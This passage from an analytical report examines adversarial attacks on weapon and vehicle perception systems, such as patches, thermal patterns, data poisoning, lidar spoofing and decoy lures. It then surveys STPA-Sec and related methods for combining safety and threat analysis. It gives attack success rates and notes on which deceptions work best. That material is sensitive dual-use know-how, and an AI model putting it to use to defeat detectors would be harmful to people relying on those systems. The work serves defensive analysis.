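Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the type of patch that worked best in digital tests worked less well outdoors. They had white-box access to the detector, an older model called YOLOv3 that they had trained to find cars in overhead photographs. In digital tests, strips on the ground around a car lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for a patch on the roof. In outdoor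 footage from about 40 metres up, roof patches cut the average confidence score to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while ground strips left it at 43% in one test and 75% in another. Over a car park, from about 60 metres, roof patches left it at between 21% and 75%. The table of physical results credits a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these figures may be older than the digital ones.

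The reversal probably occurs because a patch on the roof moves with the car, while strips on the ground have to be in the right position relative to it. A small error in placing the strips or a new camera angle spoils their effect.

The digital tests also included random patterns that were not designed to deceive a detector. The table below gives average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many vehicles a detector finds and how many of its reports are false alarms. With no patch, the detector scored 56.2.

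| Position of the patch | Score with a random pattern | Score with a computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| On the ground around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| On the ground on two sides | 39.7 | 10.9 |

Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns caused most of the damage, rather than mere covering. Their confidence measure supports this, since a random roof patch lowered the detector's confidence by only 29%. But measured by average precision, the random roof patch lowered the detector's performance by 36 points and computing the pattern lowered it by another 14, so an enemy facing this detector could have got much of the benefit from a sheet of random colours.

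This does not hold for every detector. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, attacked detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras to find vehicles from drones. In digital tests on one drone image dataset, their computed patch hid between 57.5% and 70.4% of the vehicles that the detectors otherwise found, depending on the detector. Random patches hid between 2.4% and 11.2%. These detectors had average precision above 90 before the attack, and more accurate detectors may be harder to disturb with a random patch. The two studies also measured success differently, so the comparison is rough.

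The patch affects both cameras because its colours warm up by different amounts in sunlight, which gives it a thermal pattern as well as a visible one. The effect should be much weaker at night, when the sun no longer heats the patch.

Long and colleagues also tested each patch on detectors other than the one they had computed it for, and the patches still hid between 45.2% and 57.4% of vehicles. An enemy who has no copy of a weapon's model could therefore compute a patch on a public detector and hope that it transfers. But Long and colleagues had trained all the detectors on the same vehicle images. A weapon's developers would use their own images, so a patch could lose more of its effect when transferred to the weapon.

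The physical tests were less thorough than the digital ones. Long and colleagues put patches on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from drones, but they mainly present examples and give no overall success rate. The patches worked only at distances between about 10 and 100 metres and within a limited range of angles. The drones in September's Ukrainian tests had to lock on to a vehicle from at least 500 metres away, so with similar optics a patch might take effect only after the drone had locked on. A drone flying at 30 metres per second would then cover the last 100 metres in just over three seconds.

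In one of their digital tests, on another set of drone images, raising the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the share of vehicles hidden by the patch from 64.0% to 75.6%. A patch only has to push the score below the threshold, and a higher threshold makes that easier. A designer who raises the threshold to avoid attacking tractors therefore also makes it easier for an enemy to hide tanks.

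*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports the highest physical success rate in this group, 92.59%, for a cold patch that targets thermal detection of people. The patch is meant to work on many people and in many scenes, and was first tested digitally on nine detectors. Soldiers could use such a patch to hide. If a weapon used a thermal detector to call off attacks near people, the same weakness would also disable that safeguard.

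Radar has received less physical testing. *SAIPAS* (2025) concerns synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. In simulation, metal reflectors caused one target classifier to fail 69.1% of the time, even as the radar's viewing angle changed. The attack assumed white-box access to the classifier and was not tested with physical reflectors. A real radar image would contain clutter and positioning errors that a simulation can easily leave out.

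The attacks in all four studies are meant to stop software from recognising something that is there, which in a weapon would cause a missed engagement. To cause a false engagement, an enemy would have to make the software report a tank where there is a bus or nothing. Evidence for this kind of attack comes mainly from research on self-driving cars. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe printed posters on a road surface that made camera-based detectors report objects that were not there, in both physical and digital tests. A false obstacle on a road differs considerably from a false military target seen from the air, and for civilians near a target, this gap in the evidence matters more than the hiding of trucks.

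### Corrupting the training data

Camouflage and adversarial patterns protect only the objects an enemy applies them to, whereas corrupted training data can affect every weapon that uses the resulting model.

An enemy with some influence over a model's training data can deceive it without knowing the finished model, which may not exist yet. He may not have to break into a computer. If developers photograph a battlefield and label the enemy's decoys as real tanks, their software will learn to attack decoys. To hide a vehicle instead, he would want images of it to be mislabeled or missing from the data.

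Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have planted a backdoor in a lidar detector through its training data. An enemy would find such an attack hard to time, because he must guess, perhaps years in advance, which images a developer will use, and the developer may later discard them or retrain the model on better ones. A successful attack would also be hard to tell from an ordinary labelling mistake, since mislabelled decoys have the same effect whether or not the enemy meant them to fool the developers.

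### From a wrong output to a wrong attack

An error in the detector harms nobody until it changes what the weapon does. Suppose a truck carries a patch that makes a drone's camera software miss it in 70% of frames. In a research paper this would count as a strong attack. But the drone may have tracked the truck from further away, and its tracking software can bridge short gaps. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of missing the truck in ten frames running would be

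0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Misses are not really independent, because the camera views the same patch from nearly the same angle each time, so the true figure lies somewhere between 3% and 70%. The patch has to work almost continuously, and a single percentage for all frames doesn't show whether it does.

If a patch on a truck causes a drone's camera to lose it, a thermal sensor may still keep the track alive by detecting the hot engine. The drone loses its target if sensor fusion gives more weight to the camera. If fusion gives more weight to the thermal sensor, the track reaches the decision stage with a label from earlier frames, and the attack goes ahead even though the patch reduced the detector's accuracy.

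Zhang and colleagues traced errors through vehicles in this way for each attack they reviewed. They graphed every step from the sensor to the physical result, along with the conditions for each step. The graphs rest on expert judgement. Two specialists drew each one separately and then settled their differences, and 15 other researchers later checked a sample. The graphs cover civil vehicles, so applying them to weapons takes some inference.

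Six of the eight findings that Zhang and colleagues drew from the graphs describe obstacles for an attacker. One is sensor fusion, which the literature has largely ignored. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or positioning had been tested against a system that combined sensors, so most published success rates come from systems that are easier to attack than many real vehicles would be. Weather, light and ignorance of the exact system also make the attacker's planned effect less precise. Finally, the attacker needs to sustain an error from frame to frame. In one earlier study, sustaining a false prediction over six frames was substantially harder than producing it in one.

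Distance also limits attempts to deceive a self-driving car. The car brakes hard only for close objects, which are the most difficult to fake because the sensor records them in detail. Weapons probably have less of this protection because they search for distant targets, and a distant vehicle covers few pixels.

The other two obstacles are the vehicle's other software and the circumstances in which an error occurs. Researchers often test attacks on a few connected neural networks, but working vehicles also have simple rules that discard odd results. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese firm Baidu, may not predict any movement for an object that is barely moving, so an attack that relies on a false prediction about a parked car would fail. Some errors, such as a misread traffic sign or a delay in detection, cause an accident only in particular situations. For a weapon, limits on time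 and area could similarly rule out a false target in the wrong place.

Together, these obstacles can stop even a strong attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks kept more than 70% of objects from being detected but did not change how the vehicle as a whole behaved.

One of the two remaining findings is that tracking and prediction can turn a small, sustained detection error into a large one, for instance by projecting a slightly misplaced car into the vehicle's path. The other is that an error in the vehicle's own position affects almost everything else, because the vehicle uses that position to work out where other objects are. In a weapon, such an error could make a civilian area appear to lie within the permitted limits.

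Fusion also fails when the false data agree with the true data. In 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues demonstrated this on systems that combine a camera with lidar. A single camera measures direction well but distance badly, so when they placed false laser returns in the same direction as a real car, the camera confirmed that a car was there and the system accepted the wrong distance. The attack did not require knowledge of the model. According to Gupta and Passerone, the team tried it on three lidar-only models and on five that combined lidar and camera in three different ways. Miroslav Pajic, a member of the team, reports in his slides *Securing Autonomy for Contested World* that a few false frames were enough to cause dangerous predictions in their case studies. In simulation, the attack also worked against Apollo, and in one case a nonexistent car seemed to accelerate towards the vehicle.

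This attack is dated because lidar makers have introduced countermeasures, but two sensors are still a strong check only if it is hard to deceive both in the same way or to make one reinforce the other's error. The patch that affects ordinary and thermal cameras together exploits the same weakness.

Zhang and colleagues also identified twelve routes that researchers had largely overlooked, most of which exploit links between parts of the system:

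- Three use wrong labels, either to break up an object's track or to make the vehicle treat the object as something else.
- Four disturb tracking or prediction by other means: false lidar returns, a blurred camera image, a position error, or a combined attack on several stages.
- One delays the data from a sensor, so that the system combines measurements from different moments.
- Two attack a pair of sensors together, either camera and lidar or satellite navigation and motion sensors.
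- Two aim at the vehicle's decisions, by placing false objects where its planning rules handle them badly or by using several attacks in sequence.

The researchers tested three of these errors on recorded driving data by introducing them directly into the software. When they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and started again, leaving too little data to predict its movement. A one-second delay in the lidar data caused the system to miss a vehicle ten metres ahead. A position error of less than a metre caused it to predict that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle. The tests show the effects of these errors, but not that an attacker could cause them from outside the vehicle.

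Causing half a second of wrong labels may be easier than staying continuously invisible, and this is probably the most relevant of the three results for weapons. If a weapon discards a track whenever the label changes, an enemy can interrupt an engagement without hiding anything. If it keeps the old label, it can carry an army truck's label over to a civilian van.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how many perception errors go on to affect a system's behaviour. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, warn that a weakness in perception rarely stays isolated, and that fusion can even amplify it. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the barriers that stop errors from spreading. The difference seems to come partly from the systems they have in mind. Nguyen and colleagues tested small robot cars that steered by one camera, with no second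 sensor to check it and little else to stop an error from affecting the steering. When they projected false lane lines onto the track, the cars' steering deviated strongly.

Many cheap weapons resemble the robot car more than the self-driving one. The drones at Zaporizhzhia reportedly used cameras both to navigate and to find targets, and had no operator to notice a mistake. False targets are also more effective against such weapons than against cars, because a car that brakes for a vehicle that isn't there can drive on a moment later, whereas a weapon that dives on one can't be used again. To hide a real target, the enemy must keep up the deception until the weapon gives up or flies past, but a false target only has to last until the weapon commits to an attack.

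### Whether computed patterns matter in war

The web page for DARPA's *SABER* programme says, as Bastian's briefing does, that nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. Researchers have shown that poisoning, patches and model theft are possible, but usually in simulation or in surroundings far more controlled than a battlefield. The physical tests described above fit this description, since they used cooperative drivers, civilian cars or pedestrians, and detectors that the researchers had chosen.

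The strongest practical objection to computed patterns is that an enemy may not need them. A net or an inflatable tank works without a copy of the model and keeps working when developers update the weapon's software. A pattern computed against one model may lose its effect after an update, and the enemy might not find out until a drone hits a truck carrying the pattern. Crude tricks can also exploit gaps in training. A detector trained on people walking upright might miss someone crawling under a cardboard box, just as a classifier can fail on an overturned truck. The random roof patches in Woo and Lee's digital tests also suggest that an enemy may not need computed patterns, at least against weak detectors.

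David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the threat from computed attacks more seriously in an opinion piece for IEEE Spectrum. He accepts that they take considerable effort and would be rare in everyday life, but military systems face opponents with the time and ability to carry them out. Armies also have the most reason to use machines where soldiers would be in the most danger, and the enemy tends to have the most control over the surroundings there. Danks adds that these attacks can cause errors no ordinary trick would cause in a person, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle. His main remedy is to keep people involved, since they can usually recognise such an error, but an autonomous weapon operates without that check.

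The risk that autonomous weapons will be captured strengthens his case, because capture could give an enemy the actual model to compute patterns against. Mass deployment strengthens it too. Spending months on a pattern that defeats one expensive missile makes little sense, but the effort may be worthwhile if thousands of drones run the same software. Long and colleagues found that their patches kept most of their effect on detectors they had not been computed for, which suggests that capture helps but may not be essential.

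A truck can keep driving with a patterned patch on its roof, which it cannot do under a net. A pattern can also be designed to deceive only the software, while an inflatable tank may attract artillery and piloted drones as well as autonomous ones.

For an army that has to choose today, nets and decoys look like the better investment, with computed patterns added once it has captured a model worth the effort. This judgement is based on cost and could change quickly as more weapons share the same commercial computers and detectors. DARPA's statement also does not mean that the risk is small. On the same page, DARPA says that the Pentagon has only a limited ability to test its deployed systems for these weaknesses, and that the risks remain "largely unknown". Under the programme, DARPA plans to assemble a team of attackers to examine ground and air systems that could enter service within one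 to three years.

Battlefield evidence may emerge slowly even if attacks on sensors and classifiers work. When a drone flies past a truck painted to deceive it, the drone's users may never learn that the truck was there. If they do, they still have to work out whether the paint, the weather or a dirty lens kept the drone from detecting it.

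## How the two analyses are joined

The main reason for doing safety analysis and threat analysis together is that an ordinary classifier mistake and an enemy's deception can cause the same harm, and the same precaution might prevent it in both cases. After a drone kills the people in a civilian van, the drone's users may never learn which of the two led to the attack. Analysts who start from the attack can look for accidental and hostile causes together, whereas two separate teams may each assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

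### Starting from the loss

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) traces STPA-Sec, the variant of STPA that includes attackers, to William Young and Nancy Leveson. They treated security as another system property that engineers could analyse the way they already analysed safety.

STPA-Sec starts with the losses that a system's users cannot accept, whereas security analysts often start with known threats and look for a defence against each. Its steps are the same as STPA's until the last, in which analysts look for deliberate as well as accidental causes of each unsafe command.

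An invented loitering munition shows how the steps fit together. Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area until they find a target, then dive into it. This one searches a stretch of road for army trucks using a camera and a thermal sensor, each with its own classifier, and attacks only if both classifiers confirm a truck. Its operators load the area, time limit and target profile before launch and cannot contact it afterwards.

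The analysts first agree on the losses, in order of importance: civilians or friendly troops die, the enemy's trucks get through, the munition is wasted, or the enemy obtains a working copy of the model. They then list the hazards, the states that could lead to those losses. The munition might be armed while its model labels a civilian van as a truck. It might be armed outside the permitted area, fail to track a truck in plain view, or lie intact in an enemy field.

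Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what commands each part. The operators control the engagement software through the settings they load, and the software controls steering and the warhead. The sensors and the navigation system send information back to the software, but nothing goes back to the operators after launch, so from then on only the software can prevent a loss.

The analysts then list the unsafe commands, look for accidental and hostile causes of each, and write a requirement.

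| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Hostile cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a civilian van | A heavy load gives the van the outline and engine heat of a truck | The enemy makes a van resemble a truck to both sensors | The munition must view the vehicle from a second angle before it attacks |
| Attack outside the permitted area | The navigation system drifts | The enemy transmits a false satellite signal | The munition must compare two independent estimates of its position and break off if they disagree |
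| No attack on a truck in view | Fog dims the camera image and a hot road masks the engine | Camouflage or a computed pattern hides the truck | The munition must keep a track through short gaps in detection |
| Attack continued too long | A bus pulls up beside the truck during the dive | The enemy blinds the camera during the dive, so the software misses the bus | The munition must break off if it loses a clear view while it can still turn away |
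| No command to erase the model after a failed flight | A flat battery brings the munition down before the software can act | The enemy catches the munition in a net | The model must become unreadable when the power fails |

In each row, the accident and the attack have the same result, either a wrong reading of the scene or a missed chance to act, so the analysts can write one requirement for both. Meeting that requirement may take more than one remedy, though. More training images of loaded vans would make the accidental error in the first row rarer, but would do little against an enemy who builds a better disguise.

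The same difficulty appears in a study of how crewless boats find their position. *Securing Navigation of Unmanned Maritime Systems* (Omitola, Downes and colleagues, 2018) applies STPA and STPA-Sec to the problem. Its table of causes includes false satellite signals, genuine signals that an attacker has recorded and rebroadcast, and signals altered by accident. For all three, the paper requires the navigation module to assure the integrity of the signals it receives. But a check that catches garbled data could easily accept a rebroadcast signal, because its content is genuine. The table also includes a badly placed antenna and users who trust the satellite position too much, both of which a threat analyst working alone might have left out.

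*A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) applied a modified STPA-Sec to a small military reconnaissance drone. An analyst questioned two commanders and two of the drone's designers about what the mission needed and what they would do if parts of the drone stopped working. The worst loss they identified, ahead of losing the drone itself, was the loss of people or equipment because the drone had sent back wrong information or none.

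That ranking determined what to protect. Carter and colleagues put the integrity of the video feed first because the mission would fail without it. They put satellite navigation lower because the drone could fall back on inertial navigation, which works out position from the drone's own movements. An analyst who started from a list of well-known attacks might have begun with satellite spoofing instead. The study shows that the method can set priorities, but it provides no evidence that the drone became harder to attack, because the group did not work out how to protect the video feed or test any defences.

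They also argue that the same machine may need different security on different missions. If the munition searched for warships in an empty sea, a false engagement with a civilian vehicle would hardly matter, and the analysts might rank the loss of the model near the top. If it searched over a road through villages, the first row of the table would come first.

One criticism of STPA-Sec is that it neglects matters that affect security but not safety. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* gives the confidentiality of data as an example. Analysts can partly solve this by counting a leak as a loss, as Carter and colleagues did with classified technology and the munition example does with the model. They still have to work out where the data could leak, and the paper finds that STPA-Sec gives them little help with that.

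### Two sensors and one deception

The requirement that both classifiers confirm a truck looks like a strong safeguard against attacking civilian vehicles. All the numbers in the following calculation are illustrative. Suppose that each sensor wrongly confirms a civilian vehicle as a truck with probability 0.01. If the errors are independent, the probability that both do so is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

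or one encounter in 10,000. Now suppose that in 1% of encounters the enemy uses a deception that acts on both sensors, and that it defeats both with probability 0.4. The total becomes

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0041

which is about 41 times higher. The deception is a common-cause failure, and it accounts for almost 98% of the false confirmations even though 99% of encounters involve no deception at all.

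Making each sensor ten times more accurate on ordinary vehicles would reduce the total only from 0.0041 to 0.0040, while halving the success rate of the deception would nearly halve it. A safety team that knew only the figure of 0.0001 might therefore mistakenly spend its whole budget on sensor accuracy.

An analyst cannot estimate the 1% and the 0.4 separately and multiply them as if neither affected the other, because the enemy chooses how often to use a deception partly according to how well it works. The frequency of fog, by contrast, does not depend on how badly the munition performs in it, so an analyst can count foggy days and expect roughly the same number next year.

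| Share of encounters with deception | Probability of a false confirmation | Compared with no deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | the same |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 5 times |
| 1% | 0.0041 | 41 times |
| 10% | 0.0401 | 401 times |
| 100% | 0.4 | 4,000 times |

The munition and its sensors are identical in every row. In peacetime trials without an opposing team, the share is zero and the munition appears to meet its target of one in 10,000. The share could also stay at zero in war, because an enemy gains from an attack on a civilian van only if he wants to discredit the munition's users or use up their munitions, and he may be unwilling to endanger his own citizens. Counts of past encounters cannot establish whether it will stay at zero, because they record what the enemy chose to do before he had his current knowledge.

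### The car industry's combined workflow

Carmakers similarly have separate standards for accidents and attacks. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They rate each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver could still prevent the harm). Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, they carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates each threat by its impact and by how feasible the attack is.

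Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combined the two for the neural networks that interpret camera images in self-driving cars. Their workflow has six steps:

1. Define the system once for both analyses: a network that receives camera images and passes a list of objects, or a labelled map of the scene, to the planning software.
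2. List its functions and how they could fail, and list the assets an attacker could compromise. They chose three assets: the sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs.
3. Identify the hazards and the threats.
4. Rate the severity, exposure and controllability of each hazard, and the impact and feasibility of each threat.
5. Turn the ratings into a required safety level for each hazard and a risk level for each threat.
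6. Set a safety goal for each hazard, and decide whether to reduce or accept the risk from each threat.

They applied the workflow to five known weaknesses of neural networks. The ratings in the table are for the main threat to the network's behaviour or outputs.

| Weakness | As an accident | As an attack | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on unfamiliar data | The car misses an object in conditions it has not met before | Someone places an unfamiliar object in front of it | High |
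| Needs heavy computation | The car perceives a danger too late to brake | Flickering lights or other rapid changes slow the network | Medium |
| Cannot explain its outputs | Engineers overlook a fault because they cannot trace decisions | Someone causes errors that are hard to trace | Medium |
| Gives implausible outputs | A false obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre | Someone inserts an object that makes no physical sense | Medium |
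| Is sensitive to small changes | A crafted input causes a crash or a missed detection | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | High |

Pavlitska and colleagues found that implausible outputs had a fairly low impact on safety but posed a higher security risk, because an attacker could produce them on purpose. Similarly, the munition might almost never see a truck-shaped object half the size of a truck by accident, but an enemy who knew that the software ignored size could build such decoys cheaply. A team that considered only accidents might therefore leave out a size check.

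The ratings are less convincing than the steps. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned them by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider group of experts. They rated training data poisoning as highly feasible because they considered manipulated images easy to inject. Someone who expected developers to discard most of those images could rate it low, and the method provides no way to decide which rating is right.

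The last row of the table has another problem. Pavlitska and colleagues listed crafted inputs as both hazards and threats, and HARA requires an exposure rating for every hazard. Rating exposure to crafted inputs means treating an attacker's decisions like road conditions, which is the same mistake as treating the 1% in the munition calculation as a frequency.

### Simulating the attacks that the analysis finds

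A list of attack scenarios doesn't show which would cause harm. In *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) used STPA to find scenarios and then ran them in a simulator. They wanted to fill a gap between two car standards. ISO/PAS 21448, which covers the safety limits of sensors and software that work as designed, left out security, and ISO/SAE 21434 did not address specific threats such as sensor attacks.

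Their example was automatic emergency braking in a car with radar, cameras and lidar. They defined five safety constraints, such as that the car must brake within a set time when an object ahead is closer than a set distance. They used STPA to identify 21 unsafe commands, 14 of them related to emergency braking, and from these they derived 15 hazard scenarios. They then collected published attacks on the three kinds of sensor and sorted them by effect into 11 types. Matching these types to the hazard scenarios produced 102 attack scenarios.

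The simulator has both the true position of every object and the position the sensors report. It can therefore calculate how the car brakes and how it should have braked, and the difference shows whether an attack has broken the constraint. Comparing the braking is useful because an attack may distort a sensor's output considerably without changing how the car brakes.

In the published runs, a pedestrian stepped out from behind parked vehicles in front of a car travelling at 25 kilometres an hour, while an attacker ahead jammed the car's radar. With radar alone, the car was more likely to hit the pedestrian if the jammer was stronger or closer. With the jammer 30 metres away, the radar detected the pedestrian only when the car had almost reached him. When Shimizu and colleagues added the camera, the car stopped in time.

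Nobody attacked the camera in that run, so the result shows only that a second sensor helps when the enemy defeats one of the two. This corresponds to the optimistic case in the munition calculation. Testing the pessimistic case would require a deception that acts on both sensors.

Shimizu and colleagues also varied how many detections the tracking software needed before it accepted an object as real. The car crashed less often when the software required two detections in two attempts than when it required nine in twelve, but it sometimes braked too soon, which makes for an uncomfortable ride. If the munition mistook a van for a truck because it accepted the target too soon, it might kill the people inside. Its designers would therefore have reason to prefer the slower setting, even though it performed worse in the car.

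These runs covered one of the 102 attack scenarios. The radar results came out as expected, which Shimizu and colleagues say proves the simulation valid, but expected results in a simple case are weak evidence that a simulator predicts what real sensors would do. In a joint analysis, the munition's designers could still simulate a disguised van at different distances and angles to replace the invented 0.4 with an estimate, though they could not obtain the 1% that way.

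### A wargame with the same method on both sides

Analysts can list only the hostile causes they think of. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried to measure this limit by having two opposing teams use STPA-SEC. The blue team defended a swarm of surveillance drones that patrolled the edge of a base under a single human operator. The red team planned attacks without full knowledge of the system.

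The red team started from what any such swarm would have to do, such as plan a route, avoid obstacles and report intruders, and worked out which commands could be unsafe. Every function it inferred existed in the blue team's design. This suggests that an enemy can plan many attacks without capturing a drone, but may need one to compute a pattern that fools its classifier.

Both teams identified the same four losses but ranked them differently. The blue team ranked death and injury first and the loss of sensitive information last. The red team ranked that loss first, followed by the failure of the base's defence. Defenders who budget by their own ranking may therefore neglect what the enemy wants most. The blue team also overlooked one hazard on the red team's list, a drone that nobody can control.

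The red team came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. Three examples involved keeping the drones from reporting an intruder:

- The red team disguised its troops as friendly forces. This failed because the blue team identified its own people by machine-readable tags.
- It put computed patterns on its troops to hide them from the software. The blue team had considered defences, but the exercise could not settle whether they would work without a practical test.
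- It created ambiguous signs of activity elsewhere, which the drones automatically went to investigate. This succeeded, and the blue team had no defence against it.

The teams seem to have judged most outcomes by discussion, so the 10 successes out of 21 are not a measured success rate. The number of attacks the blue team did not anticipate is more informative. The team had followed STPA-Sec and still missed just over half of the attacks one opposing team thought of, and another team might have found more.

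The lure succeeded without any misclassification. The drones correctly detected something ambiguous and responded as designed. If the munition turned aside to inspect every doubtful heat source, an enemy could use a few fires to keep it away from the road until its battery ran out. Tests of the classifier alone would not reveal this weakness, but an analyst who examined the command to turn aside might notice it.

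### Putting a number on an attack

If an analyst cannot estimate how often an enemy will attack and leaves that entry in the risk matrix blank, people may treat the attack as one that will never happen. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* criticises the Pentagon's matrix on the grounds that people overlook whatever they cannot quantify.

Some engineers think the answer is better numbers. *The Unified Risk Assessment and Measurement System (URAMS)* (2022), a presentation to INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, objects to the common practice of scoring likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5. Such scores only give an order, so a team cannot meaningfully add or multiply them, or combine several risks into a total. The presentation proposes using probabilities instead and demonstrates them on an invented armed drone, the MQ-99 Berserker. Analysts used STPA-Sec to find 33 risk scenarios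 and gave each an expected loss, which is the probability of the attack multiplied by the share of the mission it would destroy.

Such estimates can be unreliable. Attacks through the supply chain had an expected loss of 5.77%, but the 90% confidence interval ran from zero to 21%. One scenario, in which an attacker tampers with the ground station's software before delivery, scored 0.281% under one of the proposed scoring models and 2.1% elsewhere in the presentation, more than seven times as much. None of the 33 scenarios appears from its title to involve a decoy or an adversarial pattern. The only one about misleading the drone's optical and infrared sensors works through the drone's radio system, and it ranked second from last. A total that looks precise can therefore omit the kinds of deception that matter most to an autonomous weapon.

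Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, more modestly proposes estimating only the probability that an attack will succeed once attempted, and leaves the probability that an enemy will attempt one to intelligence experts. An attack tree works like a fault tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. Bryant assigns a probability to each step, using historical data if available and expert judgement if not, then combines the probabilities. He accepts that experts are often overconfident and inconsistent, but argues that an estimate of 7% is more useful than "low" because testers can later check whether it was about right.

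That is a good argument, but Bryant's numbers still depend on the enemy's choices. To estimate the risk from insiders, he starts with 83 confirmed cases of people taking information out of the American military between 1985 and 2017. He estimates that about one person in a million is such an insider, multiplies by ten in case most are never caught, and concludes that the probability of there being one among a weapon's 200 operators is 0.002. The calculation assumes that the threat is spread evenly. An enemy who wanted to sabotage this weapon would try to recruit from among those 200 people, and the designers would then learn very little from the figure for the whole military. Bryant says that his approach still needs validation on real, complex systems.

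The munition's designers can make some decisions without knowing how often the enemy will attempt deception. With the illustrative numbers, deception causes more false confirmations than ordinary error once the enemy uses it in more than about one encounter in 4,000. If the designers can tolerate one false confirmation in 1,000 encounters from both causes combined, they can tolerate deception in about one encounter in 440. Judging whether an enemy at war would plausibly stay below that limit is easier than predicting the exact share. If the enemy might well exceed it, the designers have to make the deception less effective or restrict where the munition may search. The approach still depends on the estimate of 0.4, and it works only for deceptions that somebody has thought of.

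### Methods made for roads

Most of the detailed examples come from cars, and their ratings do not suit war. HARA rates a hazard as less risky if a driver can still take control. Pavlitska and colleagues thought that a driver might recover from a false obstacle, but nobody can take control of a munition that has no radio link. Every hazard of such a munition would get the worst controllability rating, so the rating would not help to rank them.

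The security ratings have the opposite problem. Pavlitska and colleagues rated attacks that use a sticker on a vehicle as only medium in feasibility because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, but an enemy who wants to hide his own truck already has access to it. Attacks on cars are also crimes that most drivers will never encounter, while soldiers must expect deception.

The systems also differ in purpose. A car should avoid hitting anything, so its designers mostly worry that it will fail to brake. The munition is meant to hit some vehicles and spare others, so an attack command can be the intended outcome or the worst one, depending on what is below. A method that counts every collision as a hazard would therefore not work for the munition.

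None of this changes the order of the steps, and STPA in particular is not specific to road vehicles. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, describe how the US Missile Defense Agency used it on the country's missile defence system, which linked radars, command posts and interceptors from programmes that had developed separately. They illustrate the method with a fictional interceptor and the hazard of an accidental launch. The interceptor's "fire enable" command lets a launch station accept live orders. If someone gives the command by mistake or too early, an accidental launch becomes possible. If nobody gives it, nothing launches, so they treat that case as a possible problem for the mission but not for safety.

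A joint analysis would have to restore the case in which the interceptors do not launch, because an enemy would want that outcome. The steps would be the same, but the list of losses would be longer. It seems reasonable to keep the civilian procedures but redo all the ratings for the weapon and its mission.

### How large the analysis becomes

The analysis grows quickly when an adversary is added to the causes. Shimizu and colleagues found 102 attack scenarios for a single function of a car, even after deliberately simplifying the diagram of its parts. Their simulator supports 278 variations of traffic scenes, so trying every attack in every scene would take more than 28,000 runs, though some combinations would make no sense. Varying the attacker's strength or position would add more. The munition has several functions to analyse, since it has to navigate, search, classify, track and attack,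 in any weather and against an enemy who can combine methods.

*Cyber Mission Thread Analysis* (Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study, similarly concludes that it is impractical to assess every US Air Force system and mission comprehensively, because each system has an enormous number of potential vulnerabilities and each vulnerability has its own complicated set of threats. It recommends judging cyber risks mainly by their effect on missions.

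Pereira and colleagues argued that STPA has a natural end, because analysts are finished once they have examined every command, whereas with a fault tree they have to rely on experience to decide when to stop. This argument holds for commands, which designers can count, but less well for hostile causes, because analysts can't list everything an enemy might think of. The blue team in the wargame finished its analysis and still missed 11 attacks.

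Starting from losses also limits the work by letting analysts ignore attacks that lead to nothing important. One requirement can also deal with many attacks, which is why Walsh and colleagues had the blue team prioritize measures that worked across several scenarios. For example, if the munition breaks off its attack whenever two independent estimates of its position disagree, the designers need not study every way of producing a false satellite signal. An enemy may exploit this rule to make the munition break off when it shouldn't, but that is a smaller problem than an attack on the wrong town.

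Software can do some of the listing. *SAMD* (2026) presents a tool that generates STPA-Sec attack scenarios for medical devices that use machine learning. It reports that existing tools did not cover STPA-Sec, and that some widely used ones left people to identify the causes by hand. Such a tool makes a long list easier to produce, but somebody still has to decide which entries matter and test them.

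### Published work on actual weapons

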